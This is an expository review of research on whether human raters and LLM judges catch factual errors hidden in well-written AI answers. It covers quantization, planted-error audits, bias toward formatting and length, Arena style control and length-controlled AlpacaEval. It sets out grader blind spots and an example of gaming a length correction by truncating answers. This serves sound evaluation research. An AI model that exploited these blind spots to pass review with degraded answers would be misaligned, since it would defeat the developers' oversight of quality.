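Raters sometimes report a larger decline than automatic tests show. Companies often *quantize* a model, which means storing its internal numbers less precisely so that it runs faster and more cheaply. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized versions of Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model, with the original. At one 4-bit setting, average scores on automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics, translation and choice of language fell by only 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese. Native-level speakers who compared the two models' answers to 150 difficult prompts reported drops of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese.

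The two kinds of percentage are not comparable. The human figure appears to be a winning margin, so −16% means that the quantized model won 42 of every 100 comparisons and the original won 58. A model can lose by that much even if its answers are only slightly worse. With 150 prompts, a margin at least that large would also occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The average drop of 10.5% across French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean is more convincing because it is based on four times as many comparisons. On an easier set of prompts, the average drop was 4.1%, and the Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model.

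Human judgment may not explain the difference. Marchisio and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the same answers and found an average drop of 12.1% on the difficult prompts, close to the human figure. The difference more likely arose because people and GPT-4 both judged full answers to hard requests, while the automatic tests mostly required something narrower, such as a multiple-choice answer or a translation.

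It is also unclear whether the decline was hidden. Raters gave an overall preference, and a native speaker may prefer one answer because it sounds more natural, which is part of surface form. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) interprets the human result this way. Its tests of a quantized Llama 3.3 70B found no disproportionate loss in other languages, but without human raters they could not have measured naturalness. If awkward phrasing explains most of the preference, the human result is weak evidence about whether people would notice wrong facts in equally natural prose.

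### Expertise

Experts in Wu and Aji's study caught gross errors that crowd workers missed, and Hosking and colleagues found several times as many factual errors as their crowd workers did. In both comparisons, however, the more expert group also worked more slowly or cared more about the result, so the difference may not be due to expertise alone.

Even experts miss many errors when they review plausible AI judgments. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in some of its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

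The experts accepted 90% of correct outputs and 56% of wrong ones, which gives a discrimination of 0.34 in the approval formula. An evaluation with graders like these would need roughly nine times as many items as one with perfect graders. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something. This fits the general difficulty of noticing omissions, although the task is specialized.

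The experts often had doubts that they didn't act on. Given one planted error and one correct output at random, they expressed less agreement with the error 77% of the time. Yet when they could revise their own ratings after seeing the system's, they did so in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. An evaluator who recorded only the revisions would have concluded that the experts could hardly tell the difference. Asking for a degree of agreement on each output recovered much more of what they had noticed. (Expert grading of legal and other professional work raises further problems, because experts can also disagree about what a good answer is.)

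### Time, practice and help from AI

The best recent evidence on the other remedies comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and obtained a trusted verdict on each from high-quality raters. They then asked members of the public, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, to research the sentences online and judge their accuracy.

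In the first round, 475 people judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, taking an average of about 2.4 minutes on each. In a later round, people from the same pool, now with more practice, reached 82.7% but took about 4.6 minutes per sentence, so the improvement could come from practice, extra time or both. Even then, about one verdict in six was wrong. These figures measure overall accuracy, and converting them into false acceptance rates would require knowing what share of the sentences were true.

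Giving raters more time may help less with longer outputs. A report can contain a hundred claims, and nobody will spend four and a half minutes on each. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge errors by language models, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported an overwhelming mental workload.

Adding more raters improves accuracy only modestly. When Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict on each sentence in the first round (from an average of 5.5 people), accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters had made mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. They must have tended to misjudge the same sentences, and adding more people does not remove errors that most of them share.

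Help from an AI can make raters more or less accurate, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Alone, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, well above the human average. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's work on the 280 sentences where it was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time.

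Raters with no help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Those who saw the search results and the selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly, and this was the only kind of help that led to a statistically significant improvement. On sentences where the model's verdict was correct, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

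Also showing raters the model's reasoning and verdict had a larger effect in both directions. Raters reached 86% accuracy when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly canceled out, even though raters saw several warnings that the model could be mistaken. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", removed the excessive trust but didn't improve accuracy either.

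Written critiques have a mixed record too. Jain and colleagues cite McAleese and others' 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in another model's output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Dividing the work between people and a fact-checking model was more successful. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict wherever it was confident, and otherwise used the majority verdict of people with access to the quotations. This combination was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. The advantage depends on people being more accurate than the model in the cases where its confidence is low, which may not last as models improve.

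The value of assistance also changed as the raters changed. By the later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

When raters get better at catching errors, approval can fall even though the system has not changed. Suppose that raters always accept 90% of correct answers, but practice cuts the share of wrong answers they accept from 60% to 40%. Approval of a system that stays 80% accurate would then fall from 84% to 80%. Rater improvement could also hide the effect of errors becoming more convincing, by offsetting the resulting rise in false acceptance. A developer that has kept its old outputs can avoid much of this by having the same people judge old and new outputs in the same session, in random order and without labels.

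## Do automated graders notice wrong content in well-written answers?

LLM judges working from their own knowledge also miss a large share of the factual mistakes that researchers plant in answers. They catch many more when given a correct answer or a source to compare against, but a gap in that source can make them overlook errors they would otherwise have caught.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

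Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, divide an LLM judge's prompt into an instruction, a question and one or more answers. The judge either scores a single answer or makes a *pairwise comparison*, in which it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The developer can also add a *rubric* (a list of criteria that the judge scores separately), ask for an explanation before the verdict, or supply a reference.

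*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automated judge grades answers in Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 questions. The judge first writes its own answer to each question, then compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers to cancel out any bias toward the first one. The benchmark turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts into an estimated win rate against the baseline, without comparing any answer with a known correct one.

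### Changing the form or changing the substance

Researchers test judges with *matched pairs* of outputs, which differ only in substance or only in surface form. To change the form, they might add headings and bullet points, pad the text or alter its tone, while keeping every claim the same. A good judge should have no preference between the two versions. To change the substance, they plant an error in an otherwise unchanged answer, and a good judge should prefer the original. Both tests also work on a reward model, since an evaluator can compare the scores it gives the two outputs.

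Only planting errors in answers tests whether a grader would detect a hidden decline in substance. A judge that gives every answer 8 out of 10 would pass every test for bias toward length, layout or tone, but it would also give 8 out of 10 to an answer in which every fact was wrong.

Conversely, a judge could strongly prefer bullet points and still be good at catching errors. In a hidden decline, the old and new answers have the same layout, so this preference raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. It distorts the comparison when the layout also changes, for example if an update adds more headings while making the facts less accurate.

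### How judges respond to changes in form

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of correcting bias in five judges. Before applying any correction, Soumik measured how strongly each judge preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, and longer text to shorter. The longer versions were about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the formatted or longer version, −1 means it always preferred the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

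| Judge | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to use, so some preference for it may be reasonable, but four of the five automated judges chose the formatted version more often than people did. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four automated judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

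Soumik also paired 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Cutting an answer changes its length as well as its substance, so a judge that simply prefers long answers would also pass. The result is more informative for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers in the other test and still chose the complete answer 96% of the time. Noticing that more than half of an answer is gone is also much easier than noticing one missing item.

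Some of the corrections helped. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict cut the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, while Gemini's accuracy stayed at 83.5%. Another common correction is to ask twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This turned some correct verdicts into ties and made all five judges less accurate on LLMBar, by up to 11 points.

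Ye and colleagues tested a wider range of influences with CALM, a framework that covers twelve biases, including favoring an answer because it cites an authority, because most people supposedly agree with it, or because the judge wrote it. In most of the tests, the judge compares two answers, then compares them again after one change, and the researchers record how often the verdict stays the same.

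The six judges, all from 2024 or earlier, changed between 2% and 12% of their verdicts when one answer became longer. They changed between 20% and 35% when it became emotional in tone. When the answers were unaltered, they changed at most 3% of their verdicts on the same set of questions.

That last comparison is essential because judges can be inconsistent for no obvious reason. On a different set of questions, GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts after the researchers added a fake citation, but it also changed 14% of its verdicts on questions from that set when nothing had changed. This is little evidence that the fake citations influenced GPT-4-Turbo. ChatGPT's figures were 34% and 9%, so they probably did influence ChatGPT.

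One of CALM's tests changes the substance of an answer by putting flawed reasoning into it. The score is still the share of verdicts that stay the same, so a judge that never noticed the flaw would get a perfect score. The six judges' scores of 92% to 98% are therefore not evidence that they can detect bad reasoning.

### A planted-error audit from start to finish

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports a large-scale test of LLM judges using planted errors. The judges it tested are now old, but the method still works, and the results show how easy it is to misread this kind of audit.

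GPT-4-Turbo answered about 500 prompts and then introduced specific kinds of errors into each answer. For factual questions, it changed a number (such as 1987 to 1887), swapped one name for another, reversed a claim or removed an important fact. Students checked every altered answer and kept it only if it clearly deserved a lower score. This left 1,884 answers with errors, 483 of them factual. Some of the others contained spelling or grammar mistakes, which change the surface form, so the factual errors are a better test for a decline in substance that the surface form hides.

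As controls, the researchers also collected 516 harmless rewrites, mostly paraphrases and other changes that did not deserve a lower score. Without them, a judge could get a perfect result by penalizing every change.

The judge then scored the original and altered answers separately, and an error counted as missed if the score stayed the same. When GPT-4-Turbo had to give a score and an explanation, it missed 54% of the factual errors, or about 261 out of 483.

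But GPT-4-Turbo also changed its score for 29% of the harmless rewrites, or about 150 out of 516. Many of the 222 apparent catches may therefore reflect the same instability. Counting an unchanged score as acceptance, the judge accepted 71% of harmless rewrites and 54% of factual errors:

discrimination = 0.71 − 0.54 = 0.17

The 95% confidence interval for samples of this size runs from about 0.11 to 0.23. A ten-point fall in accuracy would lower this judge's approval by only 1.7 points under the approval formula. An evaluator would need roughly 35 times as many items (1 / 0.17²) to detect that fall as with a perfect grader.

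The same calculation for other prompts gives the following results. All rows are for GPT-4-Turbo, and the last column is calculated by subtracting one published rate from the other.

| Grading method | Factual errors missed | Harmless rewrites accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 54% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 73% | 96% | 0.23 |
| Choice between two answers | 52% | 93% | 0.41 |
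| Choice with explanation | 46% | 74% | 0.28 |
| Choice with explanation and detailed rules | 63% | 74% | 0.11 |
| Score with explanation and reference | 11% | 63% | 0.52 |

Simple scoring prompts miss fewer errors than prompts with rubrics, so Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that they work better, but this advantage disappears after accounting for false alarms. The rubric then comes out slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. The rubric prompt used a three-point scale, which leaves less room for a score to change for any reason. Similarly, asking for an explanation in pairwise comparisons helped the judge catch a few more errors, but also made it pick a winner much more often between two equally good answers.

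What counts as a miss differs among the three methods, so comparisons between them are rough. In a pairwise comparison, the judge misses an error if it fails to choose the original. With a reference, it misses an error if it gives the altered answer full marks. The harmless rewrites also came from all types of question, not just factual ones. But the share of missed errors fell so sharply with a reference that these details are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

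Llama 3 70B's results would be misleading without the controls. With a reference, it missed only 1% of the factual errors, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Its discrimination was therefore 0.12, lower than GPT-4-Turbo's without a reference.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also checked whether the judges' explanations mentioned errors that hadn't lowered the score. Some did, but counting those errors as detected improved the results only slightly, because the explanations didn't mention most of the missed errors.

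A developer can run a smaller version of this audit on its own judge, but it needs enough answers for a reasonably precise estimate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of unaltered correct answers and 50% of those with planted errors. With 100 answers of each kind, the estimated discrimination, which is the difference between these rates, would be 0.40 with a margin of error of about 0.11.

### How much one wrong fact costs

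Even when a judge detects an error, it may not lower the score by much. Feuer and colleagues took answers from the best-scoring model in their study and changed one important fact in each, for example by replacing "always" with "never". They also told GPT-4o mini to rewrite the original answers in different styles while keeping all the factual claims. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, and it compared every version with the baseline model's answers.

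| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A system could therefore get an important fact wrong in every answer and lose only about an eighth of its score. This resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that formatting errors lowered human ratings more than factual errors did. The small penalty is partly due to the pairwise method, since an answer that is much better than its rival can contain an error and still deserve to win. But the pairwise method can't explain why sarcasm lowered scores seven times as much as a false claim did.

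Asking the judge to score correctness separately may not solve the problem. Feuer and colleagues had judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score and 0.88 with the correctness score.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that the scores for most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Correlations this high can't show which criteria matter, so they don't establish that style determines the verdict. The judge may be basing every score on one general impression. In that case, an answer that reads well will get a good correctness score even if its facts are wrong.

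The 2025 study also measured how well the judges' own scores on the five criteria explained their overall verdicts. The share of variation in the verdicts that the scores left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Some of this may be due to badly formatted replies, which the researchers recorded as "no preference". All four judges were small or old models, so stronger judges may follow a rubric more closely.

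### Higher judge scores with less knowledge

Feuer and colleagues' 2024 study also includes a case close to a real hidden decline. The researchers combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, a benchmark that measures world knowledge, instruction following and safety on more than 150,000 items. They tested three small models before and after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

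| Initial training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | LLM judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models lost knowledge, and the losses are larger than chance would easily explain (each knowledge score has a margin of error of 0.5). But the judge's score rose for all three and more than doubled for two, so a developer who relied on the judge would have seen only improvement.

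The judge may still have been right. Safety improved for all three models, by five points in one case, and the judge's scores may have reflected other real improvements. The judge also graded answers to different questions from those in the knowledge tests, as did the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation study. But the table shows that a judge's score can't replace a test of knowledge.

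Developers often check an automated grader by measuring how well it agrees with people. Among eight leading models, scores from Arena-Hard-Auto's grader correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Those two correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the grader seemed to track human approval better than test performance.

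An automated grader's high agreement with people is not much reassurance if people barely penalize errors themselves. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers, mostly from discussion sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. They scored the answers in about 5,000 of these pairs on nine qualities and fitted a simple formula to predict which answer people preferred. The weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and only 0.05 for factuality.

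The formula predicted 68% of the human choices in a test set, and three LLM judges predicted 68% or 69%. A judge could therefore match human preferences about as well as other judges do while giving almost no weight to factual accuracy.

The exact weights are not very reliable. Jahan and colleagues used automatic tools to score each quality, and noise in the factuality scores would make factuality look less important than it is. Relevance got a negative weight (−0.31), probably because it overlaps with other qualities in the formula. The low weight for factuality is more believable because the experiments with human raters had similar results.

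### What a reference adds

Without a reference, a judge has to know the answer already or work it out. In the audit above, GPT-4-Turbo missed about 25% of the errors in mathematics and reasoning but 54% of the factual ones, using the same scoring prompt. It could redo a calculation from the numbers in the question, but it could not derive a historical date. With a reference, it missed 4% and 11% respectively.

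A grader that cannot solve the task can only assess whether the answer sounds plausible, and a wrong answer from a good model usually does. Having the grader write its own answer first, as in Arena-Hard-Auto, helps only if that answer is correct. Otherwise, the grader may reject correct answers and accept those that repeat its own mistake. The risk is greater when the grader and the tested system are similar models, because they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

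A reference can be more useful if the grader checks an answer against it one claim at a time. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. They took 100 questions and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one in which most of the facts were wrong. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781. In the last version, the colonies had freed themselves from Spanish rule. The length and fluency hardly changed across versions.

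The researchers then measured how closely each grader's scores followed the damage. A correlation of −1 would mean the score fell in exact proportion to the level of damage. Six LLM judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Methods that split the answer and the reference into claims and checked which ones matched had correlations between −0.82 and −0.87.

Most of these methods used different models, but both approaches were tested with Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation was −0.74 when Llama judged the text itself. It was stronger, at −0.83, when Llama only split the text into claims and a smaller specialized model compared them.

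These correlations cover the whole range from no damage to severe damage, but a hidden decline is usually closer to the mild end. The planted errors also replaced one fact with another, which suits a method that checks facts one by one. That method might do less well on an argument whose claims are all true but whose conclusion doesn't follow.

Some of the altered answers were easier to catch than they should have been. The mildest version of the Independence Day answer gave the date of adoption as August 5, but still placed the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice this contradiction without knowing any history. To test whether a judge knows the facts, an evaluator has to remove such clues.

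### When the reference has gaps

A reference can also make a judge less careful. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. Outdated citations are a common problem with laws and contracts, but the main experiment used internet standards because their publisher records exactly which standard replaced which.

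For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old standard and three kinds of correct answer as controls:

- an answer citing the new standard
- an answer citing the old standard, but for a date before its replacement existed
- an answer citing a different old standard, which a newer one had updated without replacing

The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and Gemma 4 26B caught 31. They rarely flagged an old standard that was correct for the date in question, but each wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

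In an earlier trial, another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their date. It was flagging old documents without comparing the dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5.

Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers next deleted half the replacements, so the record wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

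| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it had the same two documents both times. In most of the missed cases, the judge approved the answer without raising any concern. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. With the warning, three of the judges again caught most or all of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss, but their false alarms also returned. These judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, instead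 of weighing one against the other.

Deleting a second random set of entries produced the same pattern, although the two sets overlapped and the samples were small. The judges were also worse at recognizing replacements when the new document had a different title. The task may therefore be harder for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original agreement.

The researchers counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. In the earlier trial, when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citation but neither document, it flagged all 24 outdated citations but identified only 11 as outdated, so counting any objection as a catch would have given it a perfect score. With both documents, it identified 22 as outdated.

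The reasons a judge gives also affect the count of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Most developers record only a judge's score or choice, so they can't tell whether the judge found the planted error or disliked something else about the answer.

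## Can a score be corrected for length and formatting?

Raters and automated judges often prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. If an update makes a model's answers less accurate but longer, the added length can offset the errors and keep the overall score level. *Style control* is a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a preference score, then removes that contribution. It can expose this kind of decline, but not one in which the answers' length and formatting stay the same.

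### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between the two. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

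The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Only differences in strength affect the probabilities, so the evaluator has to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value such as 1,000.

Rankings usually multiply the strengths by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) to put them on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

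### Adding terms for style

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method, which adds four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b* + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄)

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. Each *γ* is a coefficient for how strongly that feature affects votes, and it is the same for every model.

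If A's answer has *u* of some feature and B's has *v*, then *z* is a normalized version of (*u* − *v*) / (*u* + *v*). Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. When longer answers win more often than the models' strengths predict, the length coefficient goes up, and models that usually write long answers get lower strengths.

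| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

In the 2025 version, the length coefficient is about eight times the next largest. The coefficient for lists fell by more than two thirds once the regression included length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Because the features are correlated, a single coefficient is a poor guide to how much voters care about that feature.

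Suppose that an old and a new version of a model meet head to head and each wins half the votes. Their formatting is the same, but the new version's answers are always longer, by one unit of *z*. (LMSYS does not define its normalization, so one unit can't be converted into a number of words.) A 50% win rate means that everything inside the brackets adds up to zero:

new strength − old strength + 0.2381 × 1 = 0

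The new version is therefore weaker by 0.2381, or about 41 Elo points. The formula predicts that it would win 44% of the votes if its answers were the same length as the old ones. In this case raters penalized the loss of quality, but they also rewarded length, which hid the penalty.

### What changed in the rankings

Style control moved some models a long way in 2024. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

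| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Both models that fell in this table are smaller versions of larger ones. This would be expected if a weaker model can learn a better one's style more easily than its knowledge, as Gudibande and colleagues argued. But a preview version of the full-size Gemini 1.5 Pro also fell, from 11th to 18th overall, and the rankings alone aren't enough to determine why.

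*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and tone to the correction, using a Gemini model to sort each answer's tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. The new coefficients were all small, ranging from −0.043 for a negative tone to +0.029 for a very positive one, with emoji count close to zero.

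The data company Scale AI uses a similar adjustment in its own ranking, where users compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary conversation. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes terms for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%; the rest were losses or ties. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

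Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Style control doesn't automatically carry over from one kind of task to another. In August 2025, Arena made the score without style control the default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

The same approach can handle biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from chats that it had interrupted with a comparison. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias. The company, called LMArena in 2025, has released its ranking code, so developers can apply style control to their own votes.

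### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with the answers of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction for this benchmark a few months before Arena's. The correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

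For each request, the formula is

P(model beats baseline) = σ(*q* + *φ* × tanh(*L* / *w*) + *ψ* × *d*)

Here *q* is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and *L* is the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing by *w*, the standard deviation of those differences, puts *L* on a common scale. The function tanh levels off toward 1 or −1, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others. In it, *d* is the difficulty of the request for the baseline, and *ψ* is how much that difficulty affects this model's chances. The method computes the corrected score by deleting the length term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all 805 requests.

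Arena's correction uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval's uses a different coefficient, *φ*, for each model. AlpacaEval's correction also adjusts only for length, and it applies to a judge model's verdicts rather than human votes.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's uncorrected win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked less well for some other models. An older GPT-4's win rate still varied by 12 points, compared with 14 before. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the length one small model was told to aim for could move its corrected score between 23% and 29%.

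Some of that remaining variation may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This supports the correction less than it might seem, because Arena had not yet introduced style control. The comparison was therefore with ordinary human votes, and Dubois and colleagues warn that Arena's users may focus on surface features instead of factual accuracy.

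A correction for length can also reward a model for leaving things out. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. The published version includes a penalty that keeps *φ* small, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

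That was a deliberate attack, but something similar could happen by accident. If an update causes a model to leave out relevant details, its answers will often get shorter. Raters may notice the omissions and give the answers lower scores, and a length correction would then restore some of the lost points.

### Rewriting answers into a common style

An evaluator can also remove the differences in form before grading. A language model rewrites both versions' outputs with the same layout, tone and approximate length, and the grader sees only the rewrites. This doesn't require thousands of votes to estimate coefficients, and it can handle features that are hard to count, such as apparent confidence.

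The main risk is that the rewriting model changes the substance. It may improve an answer by correcting a wrong date, or damage one by dropping a condition or turning "probably" into a plain statement. Equalizing length is especially risky because the model has to choose what to cut from long answers and may have to pad short ones with claims that weren't in the original.

The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Let *x* be the original accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the rewrite repairs and *h* the share of correct answers that it harms. Accuracy after rewriting is

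*x* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *x*) × *r* = *r* + (1 − *r* − *h*) × *x*

so any change in accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r* − *h*. This has the same form as the approval formula for an imperfect grader, and the two losses multiply. Suppose that the rewrite repairs 20% of wrong answers and harms 5% of correct ones. A ten-point fall in accuracy becomes 7.5 points before the grader sees anything, and a grader with a discrimination of 0.25 would then report a fall of about 1.9 points.

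Those rates are hypothetical, but there is reason to doubt that *h* is zero. The best models in Laban and colleagues' experiment lost about 5% of a document's content after two edits. The repair rate is probably highest for well-known facts, which the rewriting model can correct from memory.

Before relying on the method, an evaluator can estimate *r* by planting known errors in some answers and counting how many disappear after rewriting, and estimate *h* by comparing rewritten correct answers with their originals. If the two versions differ only in layout, a simple program that strips out the headings and bold marks is safer, because it can't alter a date or a figure. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something similar when they removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's code and found that the apparent decline vanished.

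### Is length really separate from quality?

All of these corrections assume that length and formatting aren't part of what makes an answer good. But a longer set of instructions may include a step that the shorter one leaves out, and a table can make figures much easier to compare even when it adds no facts.

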